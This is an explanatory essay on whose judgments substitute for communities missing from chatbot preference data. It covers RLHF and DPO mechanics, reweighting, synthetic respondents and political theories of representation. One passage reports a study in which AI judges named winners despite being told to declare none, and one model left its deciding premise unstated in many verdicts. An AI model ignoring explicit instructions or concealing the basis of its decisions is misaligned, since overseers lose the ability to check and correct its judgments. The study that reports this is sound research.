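# Whose preferences stand in when a community's own feedback is missing

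## What it means for a group's feedback to be missing

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. First, they train a language model on a large body of writing to predict text. Then people judge its replies, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people liked. Preference data are records of which of two or more replies a person thought better. These data shape the chatbot's manners, its refusals, and the advice it gives on matters where reasonable people disagree.

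Far fewer people judge a language model's outputs than use the model, and some communities supply hardly any of the judges. A designer who wants the model to serve such a community, the target group, must get the judgments from a stand-in. The stand-in may be other people, a statistical estimate or a second language model.

### How a comparison becomes behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with example answers, most of them the contractors' own. The contractors also ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to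 predict those rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. In the last step, the language model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them in place of the contractors, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce replies with higher scores.

The scores rest on a simple assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. If replies X and Y have scores r(X) and r(Y), the predicted probability that a person prefers X is

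exp(r(X)) / (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))).

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of about 1.4 in X's favor predicts that four people in five will choose X. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The standard formula has no term for who is choosing, so when two raters disagree, the fitted gap falls between the values that would fit each of them alone. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this fits the model to an "average" preference and treats human variation as noise.

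Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model but depends on raters just as much as RLHF does. RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The optimal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β sets how heavily drift is penalised, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, which lets developers fit the model directly to the raters' comparisons. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger change where the model has the order wrong.

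### A group of one user in twenty

Suppose a chatbot has users from three groups, and a user from one group asks for advice on a hard personal decision. Reply X advises the individual alone, while Reply Y advises involving the family. The developer shows both replies to 1,000 raters.

| Group | Share of users | Raters | Share preferring X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 800 | 80% |
| B | 25% | 200 | 50% |
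| C | 5% | 0 | 20% (unknown to the designer) |

Reply X gets 640 votes from group A and 100 from group B, or 74% of the total. If all the users had voted, it would have got 69.5% (0.70 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.05 × 20). The error is only 4.5 points and X wins either way, but members of group C get a reply that four in five of them reject.

Training makes this worse because it amplifies majority preferences. A 74% share corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.05. If the starting model was equally likely to give X or Y, and β is 0.25, the optimal model gives X 98.5% of the time. With the true share of 69.5%, it still gives X 96.4% of the time, so correcting the overall figure barely helps C. The designer needs an estimate of C's own preference and a model that can act on it, either by adapting to what users say about their situation or by presenting both kinds of advice.

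C is so small that even unanimous rejection of X would have lowered the true total only to 68.5%, so the overall figure could hardly have revealed a problem. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a starker invented case in which two groups of equal size prefer an option at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model swaps the two rates. The model still matches the overall rate of 50%, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

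Real data show a milder version of this. *MixDPO* (2026) reports how strongly a small DPO-trained model favoured the replies preferred by raters at different levels of education. In both public datasets it covers, PRISM and Community Alignment, the education groups with fewer comparisons tended to fall below the average. Because these groups supplied so few comparisons, they also had little effect on that average.

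### Rules and AI ratings borrow a judgment too

Written rules can replace some human raters, but then it matters who chooses the rules. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness, though not for helpfulness, with those of a language model that picked which of two replies better fitted a written principle. About ten principles replaced tens of thousands of human judgments. The researchers had chosen the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and they thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the job.

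Designers' judgment is part of ordinary RLHF as well. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly because their labels agreed with the researchers' own, wrote the contractors' instructions, and acknowledged that the model was therefore aligned to the researchers' preferences too. A constitution improves on this by making the rules short enough to read and argue with, but it gives a community that had no part in writing them no more say than before.

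*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a growing use of automated judges to save money and reduce variability. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves the decisions to the judging model and whoever prompts it.

A rubric can also leave the choice undecided. If it rewards both respect for a user's independence and respect for family ties, it doesn't settle whether X or Y is better, and somebody or something else has to decide. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested what AI judges do when this happens. They gave six open-weight models exact results on five criteria and told them to declare no winner whenever the criteria conflicted. With step-by-step reasoning off, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, the model chose the same reply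 when the order was swapped, and that reply was always the one that won more criteria, even though the instructions expressly forbade choosing on that basis.

Reasoning nearly eliminated this problem when the rule was explicit and the scores were provided, leaving two violations in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning could not supply a trade-off that the rubric left out. When GPT-6.1-sol judged real replies under such a rubric, it failed to state the premise behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. A judge like this would in effect decide C's question for C without any record that it had done so.

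### No members, too few, or no way to tell

Group C has no members among the raters. This happens even in datasets meant to be broad. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the Community Alignment project hired 3,603 annotators and asked for their individual opinions rather than giving them a rubric. All of them lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil or India, so people living in Nigeria or Indonesia did not take part. PRISM used English-speaking crowdworkers, who according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) included people from only one African country. When a group has no members among the raters, the data contain no information about how it differs from everyone else, so any figure for it rests on an assumption.

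Sometimes a group's own members do supply judgments, but too few for a reliable estimate. If C had supplied 50 of the 1,000 raters, its proportional share, the estimate of its preference would have a standard error of about six points. With ten raters, the error is about 13 points, and a random sample could easily include anywhere from zero to four people who prefer X. Dividing the sample into narrower groups makes the estimates less reliable. Wu and Bodhwani note that an estimate by age, gender and religion together may rest on far fewer respondents than one by age and gender. Volunteers are also unevenly distributed across groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed in 35 languages, with English at 50%, German at 20%, Spanish at 10%, and the other 32 languages sharing the remaining 20%.

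Members of a group can also be present but unidentifiable. Suppose 50 raters did belong to C but the questionnaire had no question about membership. Their votes would count towards the total, but the designer still could not work out what C prefers. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) explains why sexual orientation and gender identity often go unrecorded. The people collecting data may not think to ask, the law may forbid asking, or answering may put people in danger. Some identities also shift over time and between settings, so no fixed category captures them. Religion, disability and class raise similar problems.

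Records on raters are generally thin. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) calls demographic detail like PRISM's rare among public preference datasets. Hate-speech research also depends on people labelling text, and in the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 78 datasets, more than half of those covered, report no annotator demographics. Six report sexual orientation. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues could not legally hire by demographic criteria. They sent their contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, which 19 people answered. The answers give a rough picture of the team, but because they are anonymous, they cannot be linked to the comparisons each person made.

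For many commercial models, outsiders cannot tell which of these gaps applies, if any. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documents of six model families and found little on how developers choose annotators or how annotators' backgrounds affect the data. The early papers gave more detail, but Chalkidis found no further information on who the annotators were for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who do "preference selection" through outside platforms, but that passage doesn't give their countries, languages or ages.

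The right fix depends on why the feedback is missing. A developer can fix a small sample by hiring more raters from C, but if the form leaves out a question, hiring more raters won't supply the answers.

### Four stand-ins and three standards

Designers have four main ways to fill the gap.

- Reweighting counts some raters more and others less until the sample's make-up matches the population's, as pollsters do with survey weights. It can raise B from 20% of the sample to its proper share. It can do nothing for C, which has no one to count.
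- Estimation from related groups borrows other people's answers on the theory that the groups are alike. A designer who thinks C resembles B would put C's support for X at 50%, which is 30 points too high.
- Other people can judge on the group's behalf. Raters from A might say what they think C would choose, or the designer might turn to an advocate who knows the community.
- A synthetic respondent is a language model that a designer has prompted or trained to answer as a member of C.

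Doing nothing can be measured on the same scale. A designer who keeps the 74% figure is in effect assuming that C thinks like the raters, which produces an error of 54 points.

The obvious standard for judging a stand-in is how accurately it predicts what the group would say. The true figure for C is 20%, and each method's estimate differs from it by some amount. Designers can measure that difference only where they have real answers to compare.

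Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed or left out, apart from any loss of goods or services. A stand-in that describes every member of C as deferring to family would leave out the one in five who prefer X. Tomasev and colleagues warn of a similar harm when analysts define a group through proxies, because the definitions can carry stereotypes.

Legitimacy depends on whether the people or procedures that made a decision were entitled to make it for those it affects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a designer might heed raters. Their answers may be evidence of some fact, including what a community thinks, or the raters may have authority to decide because of who they are and how they were chosen. A good forecast of C's answers provides the evidence but gives no one that authority. Entitlement also matters in choosing which questions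 to ask. Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa asks "who gets to define what counts as a safety problem", in a quotation from the news site Rest of World that appears in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (Werdmuller, 2026).

The standards can conflict. A synthetic respondent might put C's support for X at almost exactly 20% even though no one in C agreed to its use, while a council that C elected might guess 40%.

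## Who may speak for a group that has not been asked

C's elected council may be the right body to settle what the chatbot should say, even though the synthetic respondent forecasts better. A designer therefore has to decide what the substitute judgment is for before choosing its source, because the purpose determines who is a suitable rater, what to ask, and whether disagreement among raters is an error or a finding.

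### Three jobs for a rater

Besides evidence and authority, Coyne describes a third purpose, extension, in which raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the designers think the chatbot should advise the individual alone, a good rater picks X, and the designers can overrule anyone who picks Y. On the evidence model, designers who disagree with the raters have a reason to reconsider. On the authority model, the raters' choice binds the designers to some degree even if they still disagree, much as a legislature's vote binds people who think it mistaken.

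Applied to C, this yields four sets of instructions, because evidence about facts and evidence about opinions need different handling.

| Purpose | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' views | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own labels | Majority answer |
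| Evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this advice accurate? | Agreement among raters | Majority answer, usually |
| Evidence of C's views | A representative sample of C, or good judges of its opinion | Which reply would people in C prefer? | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | As a representative, which reply should the chatbot give? | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

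A check taken from the wrong row can exclude a group like C. Coyne notes that when OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its researchers, which suits the extension model. But suppose a company's designers favour X and test applicants on many questions like this one. Most members of C would fail, and the company would see a shortage of qualified applicants when it had in fact filtered out a point of view. Agreement among raters is also an unreliable check on opinions. Two random members of group B would agree about X only half the time, though neither would be wrong. Coyne suspects that mismatches like these help explain "majoritarian collapse", in which a model ignores a minority's preferences when they ought to count.

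The method of combining answers matters too. Suppose 100 members of C did answer, and 20 chose X while 80 chose Y. A reward model fitted to all 100 votes would learn a gap of about 1.4 in Y's favour. If the designer records only the majority answer, the data omit the 20 votes for X, and the Bradley–Terry formula has no finite best fit because widening the gap always makes the recorded choice more probable.

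For questions of fact, the loss can be worth it. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the raters are outsiders guessing what C thinks, and a common misconception leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, then by the same arithmetic the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

Authority to speak for a group requires more than accuracy, and Coyne thinks a lone rater has none. A group of raters might acquire some if chance or representative sampling selected them and the designers agreed to abide by the result. Even then, a panel drawn from all users would give a group as small as C little influence. A random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including nobody from C. A panel of 100 would include about five members of C, whom the other 95 could outvote every time. Coyne cites a common defence of majority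 rule, that people who lose one vote can expect to win others, but this defence is weak for a group that loses every vote about family life. Coyne also mentions the view that small minorities should have influence beyond their numbers, but does not say how much.

Few real choices fit a single model, so Coyne recommends splitting them up. The choice between X and Y contains at least three questions. One is the factual question of whether people who consult their families tend to regret their decisions less. Another is what members of C expect from a good adviser, which is a matter of C's opinion. A third is what the chatbot should do when it knows nothing about the user. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about this last question, and Coyne argues that designers may either decide it themselves or hand the decision to a representative body.

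Coyne gives two reasons for letting designers decide. The company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, and it remains clearly responsible for the result. But a few people whom nobody chose would then be deciding for everyone else. The company's interest seems strong on whether the chatbot should sound cheerful, but rather weak on whether someone should talk to their parents before leaving a marriage.

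A stand-in's judgment can carry weight for more than one reason. A jury's verdict, for example, can carry weight both because juries tend to get things right and because of how the court selected the jurors. Designers may also simply want to do whatever C would prefer, as with most stand-ins, and then the rules for evidence of C's views apply. But designers can't coherently treat a panel as independent after picking its members for agreeing with them.

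### Claiming a mandate while keeping control

Suppose a company recruits twelve people from C, keeps the seven who agreed with its staff in a trial, writes both replies they vote on, and sets aside the votes it dislikes. It then announces that C has shaped its advice on family matters. Coyne calls this misattribution, because the public account describes the group as providing evidence or holding authority while the designers still run the process according to their own views. If the advice does harm, some of the blame appears to fall on C, although the company kept control. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers avoided misattribution by saying openly whose preferences they used.

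Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warns of a similar practice, "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to many values hides an approach that rests on one. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* develops the criticism with the COMAL framework (criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy). It argues that collective projects can move beyond the developers' own values and still be "democratically suspect". In C's case, a perfectly fair vote between X and Y would solve the aggregation problem, but the company would still have set the criteria by writing the two replies. Members who wanted the chatbot to ask about their circumstances first could not vote for that.

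This is a demanding standard, and a project that falls short of it may still be more legitimate than a decision by the company alone. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for the cases in between:

- Level 0: the company decides alone.
- Level 1: a public process informs the company, which interprets the results as it likes.
- Level 2: the process produces rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure it fixed in advance.
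- Level 3: the results bind the company.
- Level 4: set conditions, such as a plan to release a new model, trigger a binding process automatically.
- Level 5: the public system also decides when and how such processes run.

They place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which gathered principles from a roughly representative sample of Americans, at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had settled beforehand on rules for editing and accepting the principles. A company at level 1 can truthfully say that it consulted people, but not that they made the decisions.

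The scale measures how much power a company gives up, and a separate set of criteria covers who receives it and how well they use it. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts that work at level 4, but Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative. A company could also bind itself to follow a simulated panel of C, which would reduce the company's discretion without giving any to C.

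### Virtual representation

Governments claimed to speak for people who had not chosen them long before chatbots existed. In 1765 the British Parliament taxed the American colonies through the Stamp Act, although the colonists elected none of its members. Whately defended the tax in *The Regulations Lately Made Concerning the Colonies*, arguing that Parliament "virtually" represented all British subjects wherever they lived. Most people in Britain could not vote either, and few thought this left them unrepresented.

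The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany, in *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (October 1765), called the theory "a mere cob-web, spread to catch the unwary". Dulany pointed out that voters in Britain owned every kind of property that non-voters owned. A tax that hurt the non-voters would therefore hurt many voters too, and Parliament would hear about it. But a tax on Americans cost British voters nothing and might lighten their own taxes.

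The best-known definition of virtual representation came later, in Edmund Burke's *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792), which described it as "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between people and trustees they had not chosen. *The Avatars of Virtual Representation* (Pârvu, 2010) explains that Burke had in mind a few broad and lasting interests, mostly economic. If Bristol and Birmingham share an interest, Bristol's member of Parliament can speak for both. Burke thought this could even work better than election, because voters sometimes choose badly.

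But Burke held that virtual representation would not last unless it had some basis in actual representation, since politicians attend to people whose favour they need. Ireland's two million or so Catholics could not vote for the Irish Parliament. Burke denied that its Protestant members represented them even virtually, and called the arrangement "power unlimited" in the hands of "an adverse description", meaning a hostile class of people.

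Estimating C's preferences from B's answers is a form of virtual representation, so the same tests apply. B's raters generally don't suffer when the chatbot gives C bad advice. They see only the replies meant for themselves, so if those improve while C's get worse, B's answers won't reflect the decline. B's 50% support for X may be a reasonable first guess about C, but B has no stake in correcting it. Including a few members of C among the raters wouldn't supply much of the basis Burke wanted either if nobody at the company needs their approval.

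Burke's theory also fits preference data badly because it lets a representative override what constituents want. He told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that government is a matter of reason and judgment rather than will, and that a member should resist local opinion when it conflicts with the general good. A trustee of that sort might give C's members Reply X for their own benefit, knowing that four in five would reject it. Someone could defend this as serving C's interests, but it would be a poor way to find out C's preferences.

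### Authorisation, accountability and shared identity

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the standard modern treatment. According to Pârvu, Pitkin defined representation as making present in some sense what is not literally present. Its formal elements are authorisation, in which the represented grant someone the right to act, and accountability, in which they can hold that person responsible afterwards. Neither guarantees good conduct in between, so Pitkin also asked what representatives do for the people they represent, and answered "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) later used this phrase to argue against the use of simulated participants.

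C's council meets the formal conditions because C elected it and can vote it out. The council guessed 40% when the true figure is 20%, but C's members can complain, which gives the council a reason to revise its view. A synthetic respondent that answers 20% today will give the same answer after C changes its mind, unless somebody retrains or re-prompts it. The designer could take complaints and update the model in response, but then the responsiveness comes from the designer and the people who complain, and it lasts only as long as the designer keeps listening.

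In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) argued that the benefits of having a stand-in who belongs to the group outweigh the drawbacks in four situations: when mistrust hinders communication, when the group has not yet worked out its interests, when others have long doubted the group's ability to govern, and when past discrimination has made the government less legitimate in the group's eyes.

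People's interests are often unsettled when a technology is new. Members of C may never have considered whether a machine should tell them to call their parents, so no archive of earlier answers would contain their view. Someone who has lived in C can reason from experience about what would be at stake, and can notice that the question itself is odd. The last two situations concern the effect of seeing members of the group in positions of power, which even an accurate statistical estimate cannot produce.

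One member of C is still not a good sample. A designer who asks a single person will hear either X or Y, with a one-in-five chance of hearing the minority view, and can't learn the 20% figure from that answer. Mansbridge listed among the costs a tendency to treat a group's members as though they shared an essence, which flattens the differences among them. According to Stanford University, the philosopher Wendy Salkin distinguishes four kinds of argument for representatives who share the group's background, including arguments from knowledge, credibility and self-determination. Accurate prediction could in principle replace the knowledge that a member of C brings, but it does little for credibility and nothing for self-determination.

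### Speaking uninvited, and declining to speak

Designers often have no elected council to turn to, and the people available to speak for C have no mandate. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people unlike oneself or less privileged. Alcoff discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native women. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because the books were making it harder for Native authors to be heard, and Cameron agreed. The writers' complaint did not depend on any error in the books, since even a sympathetic and accurate portrait can displace its subjects' own accounts.

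Alcoff rejects speaking only for oneself as a general rule, since it can leave people without allies when they need them and lets the privileged avoid responsibility for conditions they help to maintain. She proposes four checks instead. Speakers should question their urge to speak, consider how their position affects what they say and how others hear it, stay accountable for what they say, and look at its actual effects. A designer who refuses on principle to guess about C would fail the last check if the chatbot keeps giving C's members the majority's reply.

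Some representatives never volunteered. Salkin uses the term "informal political representation" for speaking on behalf of a group without holding an office. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives three examples: Greta Thunberg on climate change, Tarana Burke speaking for survivors of sexual assault and harassment, and the only Black person in a room, who becomes a representative because others treat that person as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom others keep treating as spokespersons despite repeated protests, even though neither they nor the group accept the role.

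A software company can easily make an employee the representative of a community. Somebody remembers that a colleague grew up in C and asks what "people there" would want. The colleague answers casually, and by the end of the week the answer is in the specification. C didn't choose this person, who may not know that the remark was used. Since the company made the colleague a representative, it should say what it will do with the answer, let the colleague refuse, and look for other members of C who might disagree.

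### Accuracy is not consent

Even if a synthetic respondent could predict C's answer to any question to within a point, a designer using it would not have C's permission for anything. On the evidence model, that accuracy is about as much as a designer could want. But people give permission by doing something, and predicting that they would do it does not count as their doing it, just as a perfect election forecast does not put anyone in office.

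Predicted wishes sometimes carry weight without consent, as when relatives decide for an unconscious patient. Unlike that patient, C's members can answer, but nobody has asked them. Even if four in five prefer Y, they may object to a company simulating them to find out. A prediction about X and Y does not cover that objection, or the possibility that real respondents would attach conditions to an answer, reject both replies, or change their minds after talking to one another.

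However, the chatbot will answer C's members whether or not anyone consults them, so the argument is weaker than it may seem. In the earlier example, a designer who left the raters' figure alone would end up with a model that gave Reply X 98.5% of the time, and C did not consent to that either. The lack of consent is therefore no reason to prefer the majority's figure to an estimate of C's own. It still gives designers reason to ask C when possible, keep the decision easy to reverse, avoid claiming C's approval, and favour replies that leave the choice with the user.

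Agnew and colleagues make the strongest case against simulation. They reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models, 13 of them papers or technical reports and three commercial products. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a benefit, eight lower cost, eight more diverse data, and six protecting participants from harm. Ten were broadly in favour, five were mixed, and one was critical. Agnew and colleagues list practical problems, including invented answers, attitudes that do not change after training, and poor representation of minority opinion, but accept that better models may solve them.

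Their main objection would hold however accurate the simulations became. They think participation has to give people some power over what happens. Human participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain, or report unethical work to a regulator or a journalist. A simulated participant does none of these things, and the developer who runs the simulation gains the control that participants would have had. They find this especially troubling when developers simulate marginalised groups to make up for having excluded them. They accept that substitution could be acceptable if the people concerned help set the agenda, supervise their substitutes, and can seek redress. Some communities may prefer not to take part at all, but a developer would have to ask them to know that.

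A defender of stand-ins can reply that this objection applies to using them to replace people, and that using them as evidence doesn't require the group's authorization. A designer who runs a simulation, finds that C may reject X, and then recruits members of C to check has taken no power from anyone. If the company would never have recruited them otherwise, the simulation may even have given them a chance to be heard.

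The reply is sound only if the checking actually happens. Most of the proposals in the review recommend simulation because it saves time, and a team that wants to save time has a reason to skip the follow-up. An estimate is no longer provisional once it is in the reward model and nobody plans to revisit it. The two positions therefore agree on more cases than one might expect.

| Use of the stand-in | On Agnew and colleagues' view | As provisional evidence |
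|---|---|---|
| Finding topics to ask C about, and drafting the questions | Acceptable if members of C can change the agenda | Acceptable |
| Setting a temporary default while recruiting members of C | Acceptable only if they can supervise and correct it | Acceptable if it predicts better than the existing default and has an end date |
| Setting a lasting default with no plan to ask | Unacceptable | Not covered, because the estimate has become the decision |
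| Announcing that C approves | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, because it claims authority |

The real disagreement is over temporary defaults, and its importance depends on the decision. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for handing over power when a decision burdens others, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. Someone in C who dislikes a chatbot's advice about family can say so and get a different reply, so an estimate could reasonably serve for the few weeks it takes to recruit 50 raters. If a welfare office used the same estimate to decide which families to visit, C's members could not avoid the result that way, so the office should ask them first.

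## Finding the missing groups and reweighting the people who answered

A designer can ask C's members what they want only after noticing that none of them are among the raters. The designer can find such gaps with an audit, by listing the people the model affects, comparing each group's share of them with its share of the raters, and checking whether the groups disagree about the judgments at stake. Survey weights can then correct for groups with too few raters, such as B, but not for groups with none.

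### Auditing the rater pool

Every later step depends on who is on the list. A designer could count current users, all adults in the countries where the company sells the chatbot, or everyone its advice affects, including relatives who never open it. Current users are the easiest to count but a poor basis if the chatbot already serves some of them badly. If half of C's members stopped using it for that reason, C's share of users would drop from 5% to about 2.6%, and a designer who used the new figure would roughly halve C's influence.

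The list should also include language. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are underrepresented, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. A community with few raters may therefore also have little training text.

To compare shares, the designer needs population figures from a census or a good survey, and raters' answers to the same questions. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) advise starting with social science research on which characteristics affect both who takes up rating work and how they rate. Matching raters to the population on age and gender, which are easy to collect, will barely help if people divide over X and Y along religious lines.

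Two public datasets go further than most but have obvious gaps. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through the crowdwork site Prolific. Meta's researchers hired the annotators for Community Alignment through a data-labelling platform.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in five countries |
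| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 people in the US and UK | 2,215 people across all five countries |
| Plainly missing | People who don't speak English | People in every other country |

Kirk and colleagues wanted samples that matched the census, but Prolific offered them only for Britain and the United States. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies and set quotas to give each world region a similar number of people. They report that the result still skews White, Western and educated. Neither dataset's balanced subset controls for religion or education, so if C were a religious minority, a designer could use either subset, truthfully describe the raters as balanced, and still have nobody from C.

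Feedback can miss the views of a group with plenty of raters if none of the replies they choose from express those views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries, who chose among replies written to reflect different values. In every country, some people preferred traditional replies and others secular ones, and some favoured self-expression while others put economic and physical security first. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. Nearly all the English answers leaned secular and self-expressive, which matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security.

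A grieving person who wanted some mention of faith would have to pick the least bad secular reply, and the dataset would record a preference for it. The researchers addressed this by asking one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values". On average, this raised the share of sets containing a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. They used the method to build Community Alignment. An audit should cover the replies as well as the raters.

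### Whether the groups disagree

A missing group distorts the result only if its members would have judged differently from the people who answered. Kirk and colleagues tested this by drawing panels from their American sample, letting each panel choose the language model it rated highest, and measuring how well that model suited other people. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that suited outsiders less. Panels of 100 white people chose models with a higher average rating across the whole population than representative panels of the same size did, but non-white people were worse off under the white panels' choices. A designer who looked only at the average would have concluded that excluding non-white people improved the result.

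Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, followed the effect through to the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Every prompt concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the rating scale.

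The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness, about five percentage points, than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than models trained on Black raters' ratings. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. All three differences were statistically significant.

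The study doesn't show that members of a group would find a model better if it were trained on their own group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but Ali and colleagues did not ask Black participants whether they found the models trained on Black participants' ratings less emotionally aware. Group membership also explains only part of the variation in ratings. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some groups were also poorly represented in the sample, which included only 46 people over 60.

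They found that training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority's verdict on each reply and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous verdicts. A designer who stores only the majority verdict also can't reweight the raters later, because the record no longer shows who gave which rating.

### Weights, and what they cost

The simplest correction is post-stratification, which gives every rater in a group the same weight:

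weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

| Group | Share of users | Share of raters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 0.875 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| C | 5% | 0% | Undefined (division by zero) |

The 800 raters from A now count as 700 people and the 200 from B as 250. X gets 560 weighted votes from A and 125 from B, which is 72.1% of the 950 total. This is closer to the true figure of 69.5% than the earlier 74%, and B now has the right influence relative to A. But a designer who stops here is assuming that C has the same preferences as A and B combined, so the estimate for C has improved only from 74% to 72.1%, when the true figure is 20%. With the same training settings as before, the model would give Reply X 97.8% of the time instead of 98.5%.

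Now suppose the designer replaces 20 of A's raters with 20 people from C. C's weight becomes 5% / 2%, or 2.5, while A's rises slightly to 0.897. If the new raters are typical of C, the weighted total is 69.5%.

Weights make an estimate less precise, because a few people's answers now count for more. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's survey-weighting software, use a standard measure of the cost called the effective sample size. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

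effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,066, so the effective sample is about 938. The loss is equivalent to only 62 people, which is worth accepting to include C. If only two raters had come from C, each would have had a weight of 25, the effective sample would have fallen to about 459, and one person's change of mind would have moved the total by 2.5 points.

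The effective sample of 938 applies only to the total. C's estimate still comes from 20 people, and the weights can't improve it, since they multiply all 20 answers by the same number. If C's true support for X is 20%, the margin of error is about 18 points, so a designer couldn't tell whether almost nobody in C wants X or more than a third do. The remedy is to recruit more raters from C or to use partial pooling, which makes a small group's estimate more stable by using data from other groups.

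Real projects have to balance several characteristics at once. *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,174 South Koreans to build a test of whether language models share the country's social values. People aged 60 and over make up 19.96% of the population but were only 11.47% of the respondents, which implies a weight of 1.74. The researchers also calculated weights for education, region and income, then multiplied all the weights together. This can overcorrect when the characteristics overlap. In the extreme case where the people aged 60 and over were exactly the people in the under-represented education group, the 1.74 would be applied to each of them twice, and they would make up 32% of the weighted sample.

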